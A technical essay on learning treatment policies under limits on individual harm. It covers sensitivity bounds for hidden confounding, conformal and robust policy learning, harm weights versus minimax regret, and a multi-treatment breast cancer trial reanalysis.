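The evidence does not show that treating everyone violates the limit, although Jin and Egami conclude that it does. The 3.9% is an upper bound on harm, so the true rate could be much lower. The bound is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 1.7% to 6.1%. For the policy that maximises reward, the interval is about 0.6% to 4.3%, so the test group results don't confirm that this policy complies. The proof, however, shows that it complies on average over datasets.

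The cutoff at 50 also determines which changes count as harm. Someone who would score 55 after a neutral conversation and 95 after the persuasive one does not count as harmed, because both scores are bad outcomes, but someone who would score 49 and 51 does. The guarantee covers only outcomes with two values, so a decision maker with a graded outcome has to choose such a cutoff before using the method.

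## What if treatment was not assigned at random, or the trial population differs?

Conformal policy learning relies on a trial that assigned treatment with known probabilities and recruited from the population the policy will serve. Its version for observational data assumes that the recorded features account for all confounding. These assumptions can fail because doctors may choose a treatment based on something nobody recorded, and trial participants may differ from future patients in ways that affect their outcomes.

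*Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) describes the Women's Health Initiative, whose observational data suggested that hormone replacement therapy cut coronary heart disease by 40% to 50%. In the parallel randomised trial, heart disease was so much more common among women on the therapy that the researchers stopped that arm early.

An unmeasured factor of this kind makes the success rates themselves uncertain. Let m1(x) be the success rate among people with features x who were treated, and m0(x) the rate among those who were not. The rate μ1(x) covers everyone with features x, including untreated people, whose outcomes under treatment were never observed. If an unmeasured factor influenced both treatment and outcome, m1(x) and μ1(x) can differ no matter how many records there are. The decision maker then knows only a range for each success rate, and still does not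 know how each person's outcomes with and without treatment pair up.

### A bound on the odds

To limit these ranges, one has to assume something about how strong the unmeasured factor is. The usual assumption comes from a model that Zhiqiang Tan proposed in 2006. Let e(x) be the chance of treatment among people with features x, which the records show, and let e(x, u) be the chance among those who also have the value u of the unmeasured factor. The sensitivity parameter Γ bounds how far the odds can differ:

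1/Γ ≤ [e(x, u)/(1 − e(x, u))] / [e(x)/(1 − e(x))] ≤ Γ.

With Γ = 1 there is no hidden confounding. If half of the people with features x got the treatment, their observed odds of treatment are 1. With Γ = 2, each person's true odds lie between 1/2 and 2, so their true chance of treatment lies between one third and two thirds.

This matters because a standard way to estimate how everyone would do with treatment is to count each treated person 1/e(x) times, so that they also stand in for similar people who went untreated. The correct weight is 1/e(x, u), which lies between

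1 + (1/e(x) − 1)/Γ and 1 + Γ(1/e(x) − 1).

With Γ = 2, the true value of a weight of 2 could be anywhere from 1.5 to 3. If only a tenth of similar people got the treatment, the weight is 10, and its true value could be anywhere from 5.5 to 19.

Suppose we have hospital records for 1,000 patients from group A of the three-group example. Half got the treatment, and 100 of those 500 did badly. The usual estimate of the share who would do badly if everyone got the treatment gives each of the 100 a weight of 2, so it is 100 × 2/1,000 = 0.20. If the correct weight is 3, the share is 0.30.

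The method is similar when trial participants differ from future patients, except that Γ bounds the odds of entering the trial. If people like a participant are twice as common among future patients as in the trial, that participant counts double. With Γ = 2, they might have to count as many as four times, or only once.

### Limiting bad outcomes among the treated

Ek and Zachariah use this model to control treatment risk, the share of treated people whose outcome is bad. For a policy π it is

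Q(π) = E[π(X)(1 − μ1(X))] / E[π(X)].

The formula depends on μ1(x), but not on μ0(x) or on how the two outcomes pair up. In group B, half of the people do badly with treatment, so the treatment risk of treating the group is 0.5 in every population that fits the trial, but the share whom treatment harms could be anything from 0 to 0.3. A perfect trial in the right population therefore identifies treatment risk but not the harm rate, so Ek and Zachariah have to deal only with the uncertainty that Γ describes.

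A limit on treatment risk also limits harm, because everyone whom treatment harms has a bad outcome with it. The harm rate is at most the treatment risk, Q(π), multiplied by the share of people treated. If a policy treats 70% of the population and its treatment risk is at most 0.15, it harms at most 10.5% of the population. The limit can be much too strict for a decision maker who cares only about harm, because it also counts treated people who would have had a bad outcome anyway.

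The 2025 preprint describes treating people who do not benefit as unnecessary harm. The abstract of the version for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, uses wording that fits the quantity better. It calls these people "unnecessary treated" and describes the treatment risk as a waste of resources that may also expose patients to adverse effects.

### From a weighted bound to a certified policy

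Let κ be the highest treatment risk the decision maker accepts. The goal is a policy with a high reward for which

P(Q(π̂) ≤ κ) ≥ 1 − α

for every unmeasured factor within the bound Γ. This is a per-dataset guarantee. Ek and Zachariah give each record the largest weight that Γ allows if the person received what the policy would assign, and a weight of zero otherwise. For observational data, with p(T | X) for the estimated chance of the option the person received, the weight of a matching record is

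W = 1 + Γ(1/p(T | X) − 1).

They then have upper bounds on the share of bad outcomes in the population and on the treatment risk:

1 − R(π) ≤ E[(1 − Y)W],

Q(π) ≤ E[T(1 − Y)W] / P(π treats).

The bounds are exact when Γ = 1. Otherwise they can be loose, because they use the largest permitted weight for every bad outcome, even when the weights then can't add up to the required total. For example, if 500 of 1,000 people in group B were treated, the weights of the treated must total 1,000. If 250 of the treated did badly and Γ = 2, the bound uses a weight of 3 for each bad outcome, or 750 in all. This leaves a weight of 1 for each of the 250 good outcomes, which is below the permitted minimum of 1.5. The bound on treatment risk is 0.75, but the highest value consistent with Γ = 2 is 0.625. If 80% of treated people did badly, the bound would be 1.2, although a risk can't exceed 1.

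The method has four steps:

1. Split the data at random into two parts.
2. For each setting t on a grid between 0 and 1, use the first part to find the policy with the lowest estimated bound on bad outcomes among those whose estimated risk bound is at most t. The policies are small decision trees, so that doctors can follow them.
3. Use the second part to calculate an upper confidence limit for each policy's risk bound, which is too low with probability at most α.
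4. Go through the settings from the strictest to the loosest and stop at the first whose confidence limit is not below κ. Among the settings before that one, choose the policy with the fewest estimated bad outcomes in the second part.

The confidence limit requires only a cap on the weights, not a model of the outcomes. Suppose the second part consists of 1,000 records like those from group A. For the rule that treats everyone, the estimate is 0.20 and the 90% limit is about 0.24 when Γ = 1. When Γ = 2, the estimate is 0.30 and the limit is about 0.36.

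### A gap in the proof, and a repair

Ek and Zachariah's theorem assumes that the true odds are within a factor Γ of the estimated odds, that the confidence limit is valid, and that the policy learned at t = κ meets its constraint with equality. In the proof, they infer that each policy's expected risk on new people is at most t because its average risk in the first part is at most t.

This step is wrong in general, because the first part was also used to select the policy. Suppose twenty policies treat different sets of 100 people in the first part, and each has a true risk of 0.30. The lowest of the twenty risk estimates will average about 0.21 by chance. So at t = 0.25, the search can accept a policy whose risk on new people is 0.30.

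The guarantee still holds, but by a different argument, known as fixed-sequence testing. Once the first part of the data has produced a policy for each setting, each policy's risk bound is fixed but unknown. Consider the first setting on the grid whose true risk bound exceeds κ. Step 4 can choose a policy whose true bound exceeds κ only if the confidence limit for this setting falls below κ, which happens with probability at most α. All earlier settings have true risk bounds of at most κ, so using the second part of the data to choose among them does not affect the guarantee.

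This argument doesn't require the equality condition or any link between t and the true risk. It needs no correction for the number of settings, because only one of them matters. However, the order of the settings must not depend on the second part of the data. The confidence limit is also calculated as if the share of people the policy would treat were known, so if that share is estimated, the limit must account for the error in the estimate too.

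### What happened when the assumed Γ was too small

Ek and Zachariah first simulated patients aged 30 to 80. Without treatment, 80% have a bad outcome at every age. With treatment, the share rises linearly from 0 at age 30 to 50% at age 80. They used 1,000 records for each part of the data, set α to 10% and repeated the procedure 1,000 times. With no hidden factor and Γ = 1, at least 90% of the learned policies stayed within the limit.

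The limit can reduce reward substantially in this example. Treating everyone gives a treatment risk of 0.25, and 25% of people have a bad outcome. If κ is 0.10 and the rates are known, the best policy treats only people under 50, and 52% of the population has a bad outcome.

In the next simulation, a hidden factor splits patients into two halves. One half does much worse with treatment than the other, and its odds of being treated are half what the recorded features suggest, while the other half's odds are double. At age 80, about 37% of treated patients have bad outcomes, but 55% would if everyone that age were treated. With Γ = 1, the learned policies exceeded the limit too often. With Γ = 2, the true size of the shift, they stayed within it as guaranteed, but bad outcomes were more common overall. The results were the same when the hidden factor affected entry into a randomised trial instead.

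The method was also tested on data from a class-size experiment in Tennessee, which randomly assigned pupils to small or regular classes. The treatment was a small class in first grade, and a bad outcome was a total test score at or below the median. Each of 100 random splits used half of the 4,218 pupils to learn the policies, a quarter to choose among them and a quarter to evaluate the choice. With Γ = 1, the policies stayed within every limit tested. They assigned nobody to a small class under strict limits and everybody to one under loose limits. Limits of 0.35 and 0.40 produced policies in between.

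The evaluation also assumed Γ = 1, so these results don't show the effect of hidden factors. In this application, a limit on treatment risk favours giving small classes to pupils who will probably score above the median in them, whether or not the small class is the reason.

### Choosing Γ

No data can reveal Γ, because it concerns an unmeasured factor. Ek and Zachariah suggest comparing that factor with recorded ones. They leave out one recorded feature, estimate the odds of treatment again and see how much the odds change. For the two most influential features in the class-size data, this gave a range of 1.5 to 1.7 for Γ, assuming no unmeasured factor is stronger than those two. This only illustrated the technique, because the experiment had assigned classes at random.

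The comparison is most useful for ruling out values of Γ that are too small. If leaving out age would shift the odds by a factor of 1.7, Γ = 1.1 is hard to defend without a reason to think that everything unrecorded matters less than age. But a doctor's impression of how ill a patient is could easily matter more than any recorded feature.

### Harm bounds with both kinds of ignorance

For the harm rate, suppose the success rates in the three-group example come from hospital records instead of a trial. Half of each group got the treatment, and the observed rates m0 and m1 equal the values of μ0 and μ1 used so far.

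By Bayes' rule, the odds bound means that any type of person is at most Γ times as common among the treated as among the untreated, and at least 1/Γ times as common. So the share of treated people who would have done well without treatment is at most

min(Γm0, 1 − (1 − m0)/Γ).

In group A with Γ = 2, this is 0.75. Averaging it with the 0.5 observed among the untreated gives a maximum of 0.625 for μ0. The same reasoning gives a minimum of 0.375 for μ0 and a range of 0.70 to 0.85 for μ1.

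The worst-case conditional harm rate is the smaller of μ0 and 1 − μ1, so it is largest when μ0 is as high as possible and μ1 as low as possible:

h(x) ≤ min(highest μ0(x), 1 − lowest μ1(x)).

For group A this is min(0.625, 0.30) = 0.30, up from 0.20. In group B it is 0.45, up from 0.30.

Hospital records can further tighten the upper bound on the harm rate. Whatever the confounding, the harm rate cannot exceed the share of people who were treated and did badly or were untreated and did well, the same people conformal policy learning would flag. In group B, this share is 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.40, which is lower than 0.45. *Bounding the Probabilities of Benefit and Harm Through Sensitivity Parameters and Proxies* (Peña, 2023) combines this upper bound with the bounds based on success rates.

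The table shows the largest possible harm rate in each group.

| Group | No hidden confounding | Γ = 1.5 | Γ = 2 | No limit on confounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.375 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.063 | 0.075 | 0.475 |
| Treating everyone | 0.185 | 0.231 | 0.263 | 0.403 |

For each entry, some population that fits the records has exactly that harm rate, so no entry can be lowered without a further assumption. Group C depends most on Γ. Nearly everyone in it does well, treated or not, but if there is no limit on confounding, all the untreated people who did well might have done badly with treatment.

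The reward is now uncertain too. With Γ = 2, the average effect could be as low as 0.075 in group A, −0.075 in group B and 0 in group C. To maximise the guaranteed reward under a 10% harm limit, a decision maker would treat five sixths of group A and nobody else, for a gain of at least 0.025. If there is no hidden confounding, this policy gains 0.10, compared with 0.138 for the pessimistic rule that assumes none.

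The lowest reward and the highest harm need not occur in the same population. In group A, harm reaches 30% only if everyone for whom treatment fails would have done well without it. The odds bound then implies an average effect of at least 0.25. So a decision maker who subtracts a penalty for harm from the benefit should not combine the separate worst cases.

Peña's example illustrates the same point. The confounder is membership of a minority, which the law forbids anyone to record. From the records alone, the harm rate is at most 22%. Rough limits on how far survival differs between the minority and the majority lower this bound to 18%, and recording membership would lower it to 12%. Peña then scores the treatment, counting each person it saves as 1 and each person it kills as −1.5. Combining the separate bounds on benefit and harm gives a score between −0.12 and 0.65. Excluding combinations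 that conflict with the possible average effects narrows the range to between 0.06 and 0.55. Peña prints the lower end as −0.06, but the benefit and harm rates behind it, 0.33 and 0.18, give 0.33 − 1.5 × 0.18 = 0.06.

### Doing no worse than a baseline on average

Most research on policy learning under hidden confounding concerns average outcomes, not individual harm. Kallus and Zhou (2021) look for the policy with the best worst-case improvement over a baseline, such as current care. Their algorithm alternates between finding the permitted weights that make a policy look worst compared with the baseline and adjusting the policy to improve that worst case. The weights are highest for the records that count most against the policy, and finding them takes little more than sorting.

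If the baseline is one of the permitted policies, the worst-case improvement in the sample cannot be negative, because the algorithm could return the baseline. Kallus and Zhou prove that, with high probability, the learned policy's true average outcome is then worse than the baseline's by at most an error that shrinks at a rate of 1/√n. This guarantee holds only if Γ is large enough to cover the actual confounding.

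According to *Interval Estimation of Individual-Level Causal Effects Under Unobserved Confounding* (2018), when the policy is unrestricted, the best one departs from the baseline only where every possible value of the average effect favours doing so. In the three-group example with Γ = 2 and no treatment as the baseline, it treats group A but not group B, because treatment might lower group B's success rate. This policy doesn't limit the harm rate, and treating all of group A could still harm 30% of its members.

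*Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) separates the goal of maximising the worst-case improvement over a baseline from the goal of maximising the worst-case average outcome. The two goals are the same when Γ = 1. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Hess, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) calls them equivalent, but they can differ, as they do for group B. With Γ = 2, the group's success rate could be as low as 0.375 with treatment and as low as 0.225 without it, so the second goal favours treatment. But the rate without treatment could also be as high as 0.45, so treatment might make the group worse off, and someone who wants to avoid that needs the first goal.

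Both papers also replace the bounds of Kallus and Zhou with sharp ones. The older method requires the weights to add up only across everyone who received a given treatment, whereas the sharp bounds require them to add up at every x. The newer estimators are also less affected by machine-learning models that converge slowly. In simulations by Hess and colleagues with a true Γ of 10, their policies improved the average outcome by 0.64 over random treatment, compared with 0.16 for the method of Kallus and Zhou and 0.07 for a standard method that ignores confounding. With a true Γ of 2, the standard method did best, with an improvement of 1.30 compared with 1.12 for the policies of Hess and colleagues.

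Hess and colleagues also created confounding in data from a stroke trial by deleting 60% of the patients in certain groups defined by treatment and blood pressure, and then hiding blood pressure. Their method did best with Γ = 24, although such deletions change the odds of treatment by a factor of only 2.5. The best-performing Γ can therefore be far from the actual strength of the confounding, and they could find it here only because the trial data let them measure how well each policy would do.

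Allowing for confounding can change who gets treatment as well as how many people do. Jin and colleagues compared their robust method with a standard one on data from Head Start, an American preschool programme. The standard policy offered places to only about 1% of children, who were healthier and came from higher-income families. The robust policy gave priority to children from poorer families whose mothers had less education.

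Confounding can return even in a randomised trial if people don't take the treatment they are offered. *Sharp sensitivity bounds and maximin policy learning under violations of principal ignorability* (Park, Lu and Yang, 2026) applies similar weight bounds to a lottery that let some households in Oregon apply for Medicaid, public health insurance for people on low incomes. For people who would enrol only if they won, the data became compatible with no effect on mental health once the analysis allowed for even modest hidden differences between them and other participants.

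## Is a fixed limit better than weighing harms or minimising regret?

A fixed limit on worst-case harm is one of several ways to act on a range of possible harm rates. A decision maker could instead weight harm, for example by counting killing a patient as twice as bad as failing to save one. They could also minimise regret by choosing the policy whose largest possible shortfall against the best alternative is smallest. All three use the same two success rates at each x, but they can recommend treating different people.

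### A weight on harm

Ben-Michael and colleagues work with asymmetric utilities. Treatment adds u_g for each person it helps, subtracts u_l for each person it harms, and costs c for everyone who receives it. Only the relative sizes matter, so set u_g = 1 and c = 0, and call w = u_l/u_g the harm weight. The expected gain in utility from treating people with features x is then

s(x) = b(x) − w h(x) = τ(x) − (w − 1)h(x).

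With w = 1, this is the average effect. A weight above 1 expresses the principle of doing no harm. A weight below 1 suits someone who would rather risk causing a death than fail to prevent one. Unless w is exactly 1, the gain depends on h(x), so a trial gives only a range for it. With a weight of 2.4, the ranges in the three-group example are:

| Group | τ | Range of h | Range of s |
|---|---|---|---|
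| A | 0.3 | 0 to 0.2 | 0.02 to 0.3 |
| B | 0.2 | 0 to 0.3 | −0.22 to 0.2 |
| C | 0.05 | 0 to 0.05 | −0.02 to 0.05 |

Treating group A raises utility whatever the true harm rate is. For groups B and C, we cannot determine from the trial whether treatment does more good than harm at this weight.

### When harm is known, limits and weights agree

If h(x) were known, someone who gave harm a weight of w would treat everyone with τ(x) > (w − 1)h(x). A harm limit produces the same rule, with its Lagrange multiplier β in place of w − 1, so every limit matches a weight of 1 + β.

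Suppose again that treatment harms a tenth of groups A and B and nobody in C. Any weight between 3 and 4 leads to treating A and C, as a limit of 0.04 does. At a weight of exactly 3, the decision maker is indifferent to treating group B, so every limit from 0.04 to 0.07 corresponds to that weight. These limits differ only in how much of group B the policy can treat, which the weight does not determine.

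Ben-Michael and colleagues describe the same match in an appendix, for a slightly different constrained problem. They minimise the share of people who miss out on a useful treatment, subject to a harm limit and a cap on the number treated. This objective counts only missed benefits, so harm enters the problem only through the limit. If the limit is generous, the rule could therefore treat groups that lose on average, which cannot happen when the objective is reward.

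### Three policies from one weight

When only the range of h(x) is known, choosing a weight isn't enough. Ben-Michael and colleagues look for the policy with the smallest worst-case loss of utility compared with some alternative policy, and the answer depends on the alternative. For a weight above 1 and no treatment cost, there are three cases:

- **Never treat.** The policy can do worse than this alternative only by treating people, and the loss is largest when h(x) = γ(x). The best policy treats if τ(x) ≥ (w − 1)γ(x).
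- **Always treat.** The policy can do worse only by leaving people out, and the loss is largest when harm is as low as the data allow. The best policy treats if τ(x) ≥ 0, whatever the weight.
- **The best possible policy.** This alternative knows h(x) and treats exactly where s(x) is positive. The loss compared with it is the regret. Where τ(x) is positive, leaving someone untreated can cost up to τ(x), and treating them can cost up to (w − 1)γ(x) − τ(x). Choosing the smaller of the two means treating if τ(x) ≥ (w − 1)γ(x)/2.

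Under the first rule, treatment must multiply the success rate by at least w where μ0(x) + μ1(x) is below 1, and divide the failure rate by at least w where the sum is above 1. In group A, treatment cuts the failure rate from 0.5 to 0.2, a factor of 2.5, so the policy treats this group when w = 2.4. The factors are 2 in group C and 1.67 in group B, so the policy leaves both groups untreated.

Minimax regret works the same way, but with (1 + w)/2 in place of w. Someone who thinks a harm is 2.4 times as bad as a missed benefit therefore acts as if it were only 1.7 times as bad, which is low enough to include group C.

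Maximising the worst-case utility (the maximin criterion) still requires choosing an alternative. Maximin gives the "never treat" version if leaving a person untreated always scores zero. It gives the "always treat" version if leaving a person untreated loses one point when treatment would have saved them and gains w points when treatment would have harmed them. The appendix covers both cases.

The table compares these policies with the pessimistic rule under a 10% limit. Regret is in units of utility, where one extra good outcome counts as 1.

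| Criterion | Who gets treatment | Reward gained | Worst-case harm | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% limit | A, C, 5.6% of B | 0.138 | 0.100 | 0.063 |
| Weight 2.4, against never treating | A | 0.120 | 0.080 | 0.075 |
| Weight 2.4, against always treating | Everyone | 0.195 | 0.185 | 0.072 |
| Weight 2.4, minimax regret | A, C | 0.135 | 0.095 | 0.066 |
| Weight 2.4, minimax regret with lotteries | A, 71% of C, 48% of B | 0.159 | 0.134 | 0.036 |

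The same weight can therefore lead to treating 40% of the population or all of it. The "never treat" version is the most cautious, and it is the only one that guarantees each group it treats at least as much utility as if nobody in that group were treated.

### Where the match breaks

The "never treat" version is the pessimistic rule with its penalty β† set to w − 1, so limits still correspond to weights. A 10% limit gives β† = 0.67 and a weight of 1.67, while a 5% limit gives β† = 1.5 and a weight of 2.5.

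Ben-Michael and colleagues' constrained problem does not correspond to minimising regret against the best possible policy. They explain that this policy itself depends on the unknown harm rates, so the relative importance of τ(x) and h(x) is no longer a fixed number.

In the simplest case, a limit can reproduce the minimax-regret policy. The proofs in the *Supplement to “Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities”* imply a threshold of (w − 1)γ(x)/2, which is the pessimistic rule with half the penalty on harm. But the limit then no longer reflects the weight the decision maker chose. If policies have to be simple, such as small decision trees, this connection disappears. Minimax regret then scores people by τ(x) where treatment is worthwhile even in the worst case, and by 2τ(x) − (w − 1)γ(x) where τ(x) is positive but the sign of s(x) is uncertain. No single penalty on harm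 produces both scores.

### Why minimising regret can call for a lottery

The last row of the table uses a result from Cui (2021), in *Individualized Decision-Making Under Partial Identification*. If the gain from treatment lies between L and U, with L below zero and U above it, the largest regret is smallest when the probability of treatment is

U/(U − L).

For group B this is 0.2/0.42, or 48%. The lottery roughly halves the largest regret in the example, because neither possible mistake then affects the whole group. It also raises worst-case harm to 13.4%, well over a 10% limit. No harm limit would produce this policy, because the pessimistic rule never needs to partially treat more than one group.

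In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) makes the same comparison for a planner who can divide a population between two treatments. Minimising regret splits the population when the better treatment is unknown, whereas maximin gives everyone the treatment whose lower bound is higher. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) credits Manski with first separating this kind of problem, called ambiguity, from sampling uncertainty.

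Yata (2021), in *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification*, derives an exact minimax regret rule for choosing between two policies from a finite sample of normally distributed data. The rule randomises only when the range left by partial identification is large compared with the sampling noise.

None of this shows that one criterion is right. Cui concludes that a policy can be optimal only relative to a chosen criterion, because maximin and minimax regret conflict. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2023) show in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* that, in a broad class of such problems with normally distributed data, no decision rule is at least as good as another in every possible situation and better in some. We therefore can't rule out even an absurd rule by finding another that is never worse and sometimes better. Minimax regret doesn't always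 pick out a single rule either, since infinitely many rules are optimal when the identified range is wide enough.

They also show that maximin keeps the status quo whatever the data show, because their worst case also covers the success rates, and one possibility is always that treatment makes things worse. The "never treat" version can still treat group A because Ben-Michael and colleagues take the success rates as given and consider the worst harm compatible with them. Even with the data distribution taken as given, maximin can be very cautious. In the job-training application in D'Adamo's *Orthogonal Policy Learning Under Ambiguity* (2021), both versions of maximin recommended training nobody.

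### Learning the policy from data

For all three alternatives, the worst-case loss depends only on μ0(x) and μ1(x), so Ben-Michael and colleagues can estimate it from a trial or unconfounded records. Their method has three steps:

1. Estimate each person's outcome with and without treatment, with the same correction for prediction errors as in Kallus's estimator.
2. Classify each person by which of μ0(x) and 1 − μ1(x) is smaller. Minimax regret also needs to know whether τ(x) is positive and whether treatment is worthwhile in the worst case.
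3. Combine the estimates into a score for each person, and search the permitted policies for the one that treats people with the highest total score.

Their main theorem bounds the excess loss, which is how far the learned policy's worst-case loss exceeds the smallest one possible among the permitted policies. For the "never treat" version with w above 1, the bound has three parts:

- **Flexibility of the policies.** A large set of policies is more likely to include one that fits noise. This part shrinks at a rate of √(v/n), where n is the sample size and v measures how flexible the policies are.
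- **Errors in the models.** As with Kallus's estimator, errors in the treatment and outcome models matter only when multiplied together.
- **Errors in the classification.** Each mistake counts in proportion to the gap between μ0(x) and 1 − μ1(x). The total is multiplied by the difference between the two utilities, so it disappears when w = 1.

The bound holds with probability at least 1 − 2exp(−t²/2) and includes a term of order t/√n, so a larger t makes it more certain but looser. If the gap is small for only a few people (the margin condition with exponent k), the classification part of the bound shrinks like the outcome model's largest error raised to the power 1 + k. For minimax regret, mistakes in the extra classifications add to the bound.

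D'Adamo explains why this third part is hard to remove. The usual corrections for model error approximate a formula with a straight line near the truth. Worst-case formulas have kinks, where a small error switches the formula from one expression to another, and no straight line fits there. How fast one can learn the policy therefore depends on how many people are close to a kink.

Even a perfect estimate of the worst case leaves the true loss unknown. In a simulation with samples of 100 to 10,000 people, Ben-Michael and colleagues compared the learned minimax regret policy with the best possible one. The true regret kept falling as the sample grew when the weights were equal, but levelled off above zero when they were unequal, at a value that depended on the weights.

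### Right heart catheterisation with different weights

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to the same hospital records as Wu, Jiang and Luo. They estimated that catheterisation raises 30-day mortality by 4.5 percentage points on average, with a standard error of 1.2. They varied the harm weight from 0.5 to 2. The alternative was never to catheterise when the weight was above 1, and always to catheterise when it was lower.

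The first set of policies used a patient's estimated chance of surviving two months and whether the patient had a do-not-resuscitate order. Each policy recommended the procedure for patients whose estimated chance was below a cutoff, with separate cutoffs for those with and without an order. With equal weights, the cutoff was 50% for patients without an order, and nobody with an order got the procedure. As the weight rose, the cutoff fell until no patient qualified. As the weight fell towards 0.5, the policy included almost all patients without an order and most of those with one, although the average effect was negative for many of them. Minimax regret policies changed less, and at a weight of 0.5 they still excluded everyone with an order.

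The second set consisted of decision trees with up to three successive splits, built from ten clinical variables. For each tree, the researchers estimated the largest share of patients it could harm and the largest share it could fail to help.

| Policy | Could harm up to | Could fail to help up to |
|---|---|---|
| Treats almost nobody | Almost none | 25% |
| Equal weights | 6% | Just over 18% |
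| Treats almost everyone | 30% | Almost none |

Estimated mortality was highest when almost everyone got the procedure and lowest with roughly equal weights. Moving from equal weights to giving almost no one the procedure reduces possible harm by up to 6 points but raises expected mortality.

This is useful for someone setting a limit, but the estimates are uncertain because hidden confounding is again possible and the study doesn't report testing the trees on separate patients. The equal-weights tree also has the same goal as the reward rule of Wu, Jiang and Luo, which recommended the procedure for 75% of these patients and had an estimated harm rate well above 5%, so the choice of model can evidently matter as much as the choice of weight.

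### What each approach leaves out

A harm limit is easy to state and can be checked in a trial. But a hospital can't tell from the limit alone how much reward it gives up by choosing that limit over one a percentage point higher. In the three-group example, tightening the limit from 10% to 9% lowers the reward by 0.008, and tightening it from 5% to 4% lowers the reward by 0.015.

A weight fixes this exchange rate in advance but doesn't cap the harm rate. Suppose the whole population were like group A. With a weight of 2.4, the "never treat" version would treat everyone, for a gain of 0.3 and a worst-case harm rate of 20%. Under a 10% limit, a random half would be treated, which halves both numbers. Patients with identical features would get different care, and those left untreated would miss a treatment that is worthwhile at that weight even in the worst case.

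If group A grew to half of the population and group B shrank by the same amount, treating A would use the entire harm budget under a 10% limit, and nobody in C would get the treatment. With a weight on harm instead of a limit, the decision about C would stay the same.

A limit is the better choice for someone who has to promise a maximum harm rate, such as a regulator approving a single programme. An agency that compares many treatments has more reason to put a fixed weight on harm, since it would otherwise accept a harm in one programme for a gain that it rejects as too small in another. Minimising regret suits a decision maker who worries as much about withholding a good treatment as about giving a bad one, but it reduces the effect of any extra weight they put on harm.

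Someone who chooses a limit can still calculate the weight on harm that it implies and decide whether they accept it. If a hospital's doctors believe that a harm is 2.4 times as bad as a missed benefit, a 10% limit is looser than their judgement supports, because it implies a weight of only 1.67. The hospital could also maximise worst-case utility at a weight of 2.4 while capping harm at 10%. In the three-group example, it would then treat only group A, with a worst-case harm rate of 8%, so the cap would make no difference. If everyone were like group A, the cap would halve the number treated.

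## What changes with several treatments, graded outcomes or repeated decisions?

So far the decision maker has chosen once, between treating and not treating, and every outcome has been good or bad. A cancer clinic may instead choose among ten drugs, with most patients already on one of them. A drug can help a little or a lot, and doctors may revise the choice every month. In all these cases the data still don't show how a person's potential outcomes under different treatments are related, and some cases add further unknowns.

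### Moving people from the treatment they already have

Scauda and colleagues start from a policy already in use and ask whom to move and to which treatment. Write μz(x) for the success rate of treatment z among people with features x, and z\* for the treatment with the highest success rate at x. Groups now consist of people with the same features and the same current treatment. As with two actions, the best policy ranks the groups by a priority score, the average gain divided by the worst-case harm,

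(μz\*(x) − μz(x)) / min(μz(x), 1 − μz\*(x)),

and moves people from the top of the ranking down until it reaches the harm limit.

Their numerical example has two patient groups and three treatments, numbered 0 to 2, and all six combinations are equally common. Treatment 1 is best for the first group and treatment 2 for the second.

| Group and current treatment | Success rate now | Success rate on the best treatment | Gain | Worst-case harm | Priority score |
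|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group, treatment 0 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 3.3 |
| First group, treatment 2 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 2.25 |
| Second group, treatment 0 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 8 |
| Second group, treatment 1 | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 6 |

In the second row, only 20% of patients do well now, so moving them can harm at most 20%, and the score is 0.45/0.20. In the last row, 65% do well now, but only 5% would do badly on the best treatment, so moving them can harm at most 5%, and the score is 0.30/0.05. These patients have the smallest gain in the table but the second-highest priority.

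With a 2% harm limit, this ranking moves everyone in the second group to treatment 2, along with 13% of the first-group patients on treatment 0. This raises the overall success rate by 0.128. Ranking by average gain would reach the limit by moving 80% of the first-group patients on treatment 0, and would raise the success rate by only 0.067.

### Why the best policy skips intermediate treatments

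When outcomes are only good or bad, switching to a slightly better treatment is never safer, in the worst case, than switching to a much better one. Moving the second group from treatment 0 to treatment 1 would raise its success rate from 0.55 to 0.65 and could harm up to 35% of the group. Moving it to treatment 2 would raise the rate to 0.95, four times the gain, and could harm at most 5%. In general, the worst-case harm of moving from z to z′ is the smaller of μz(x) and 1 − μz′(x), which never rises as the new treatment gets better.

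A policy could move some people from treatment 0 to 1 and equally many from 1 to 2. Moving the first group straight to 2 and leaving the second on 1 gives the same average outcome and can't cause more harm. Anyone who does well on 0 but badly on 2 would be harmed by the move from 0 to 1 if they do badly on 1, or by the move from 1 to 2 if they do well on 1. Scauda and colleagues call these direct moves "leapfrogging". A spending limit doesn't lead to the same rule, because the best treatment may be too expensive.

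### Ten drugs for breast cancer

The same paper reanalyses I-SPY2, the breast cancer trial behind its simulations. I-SPY2 compares several drugs given before surgery with a shared control treatment, and the data cover ten trial arms and four tumour subtypes. A good outcome is a pathologic complete response, meaning no invasive cancer remains at surgery. This happened in 32% of all patients and 18% of those on the control treatment.

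Here a high priority score marks a treatment that doctors might stop using for a particular subtype. The scores below can be calculated from the trial's raw counts.

| Tumour subtype | Response on control | Highest response | Gain | Worst-case harm | Priority score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triple-negative | 16 of 85 (19%) | 19 of 29 (66%), pembrolizumab | 0.47 | 0.19 | 2.5 |
| Hormone-receptor-positive, HER2-positive | 3 of 19 (16%) | 18 of 35 (51%), T-DM1 with pertuzumab | 0.36 | 0.16 | 2.3 |
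| Hormone-receptor-negative, HER2-positive | 5 of 12 (42%) | 12 of 15 (80%), pertuzumab | 0.38 | 0.20 | 1.9 |

Because the counts are small, Scauda and colleagues sorted the combinations into tiers. One combination outranks another if the posterior probability that its score is higher exceeds 70%. When they ranked by average gain, or assumed a non-negative correlation between the potential outcomes, the top tier contained only the control treatment for triple-negative tumours. When they allowed for the worst case, the top tier contained three combinations, all involving the control treatment.

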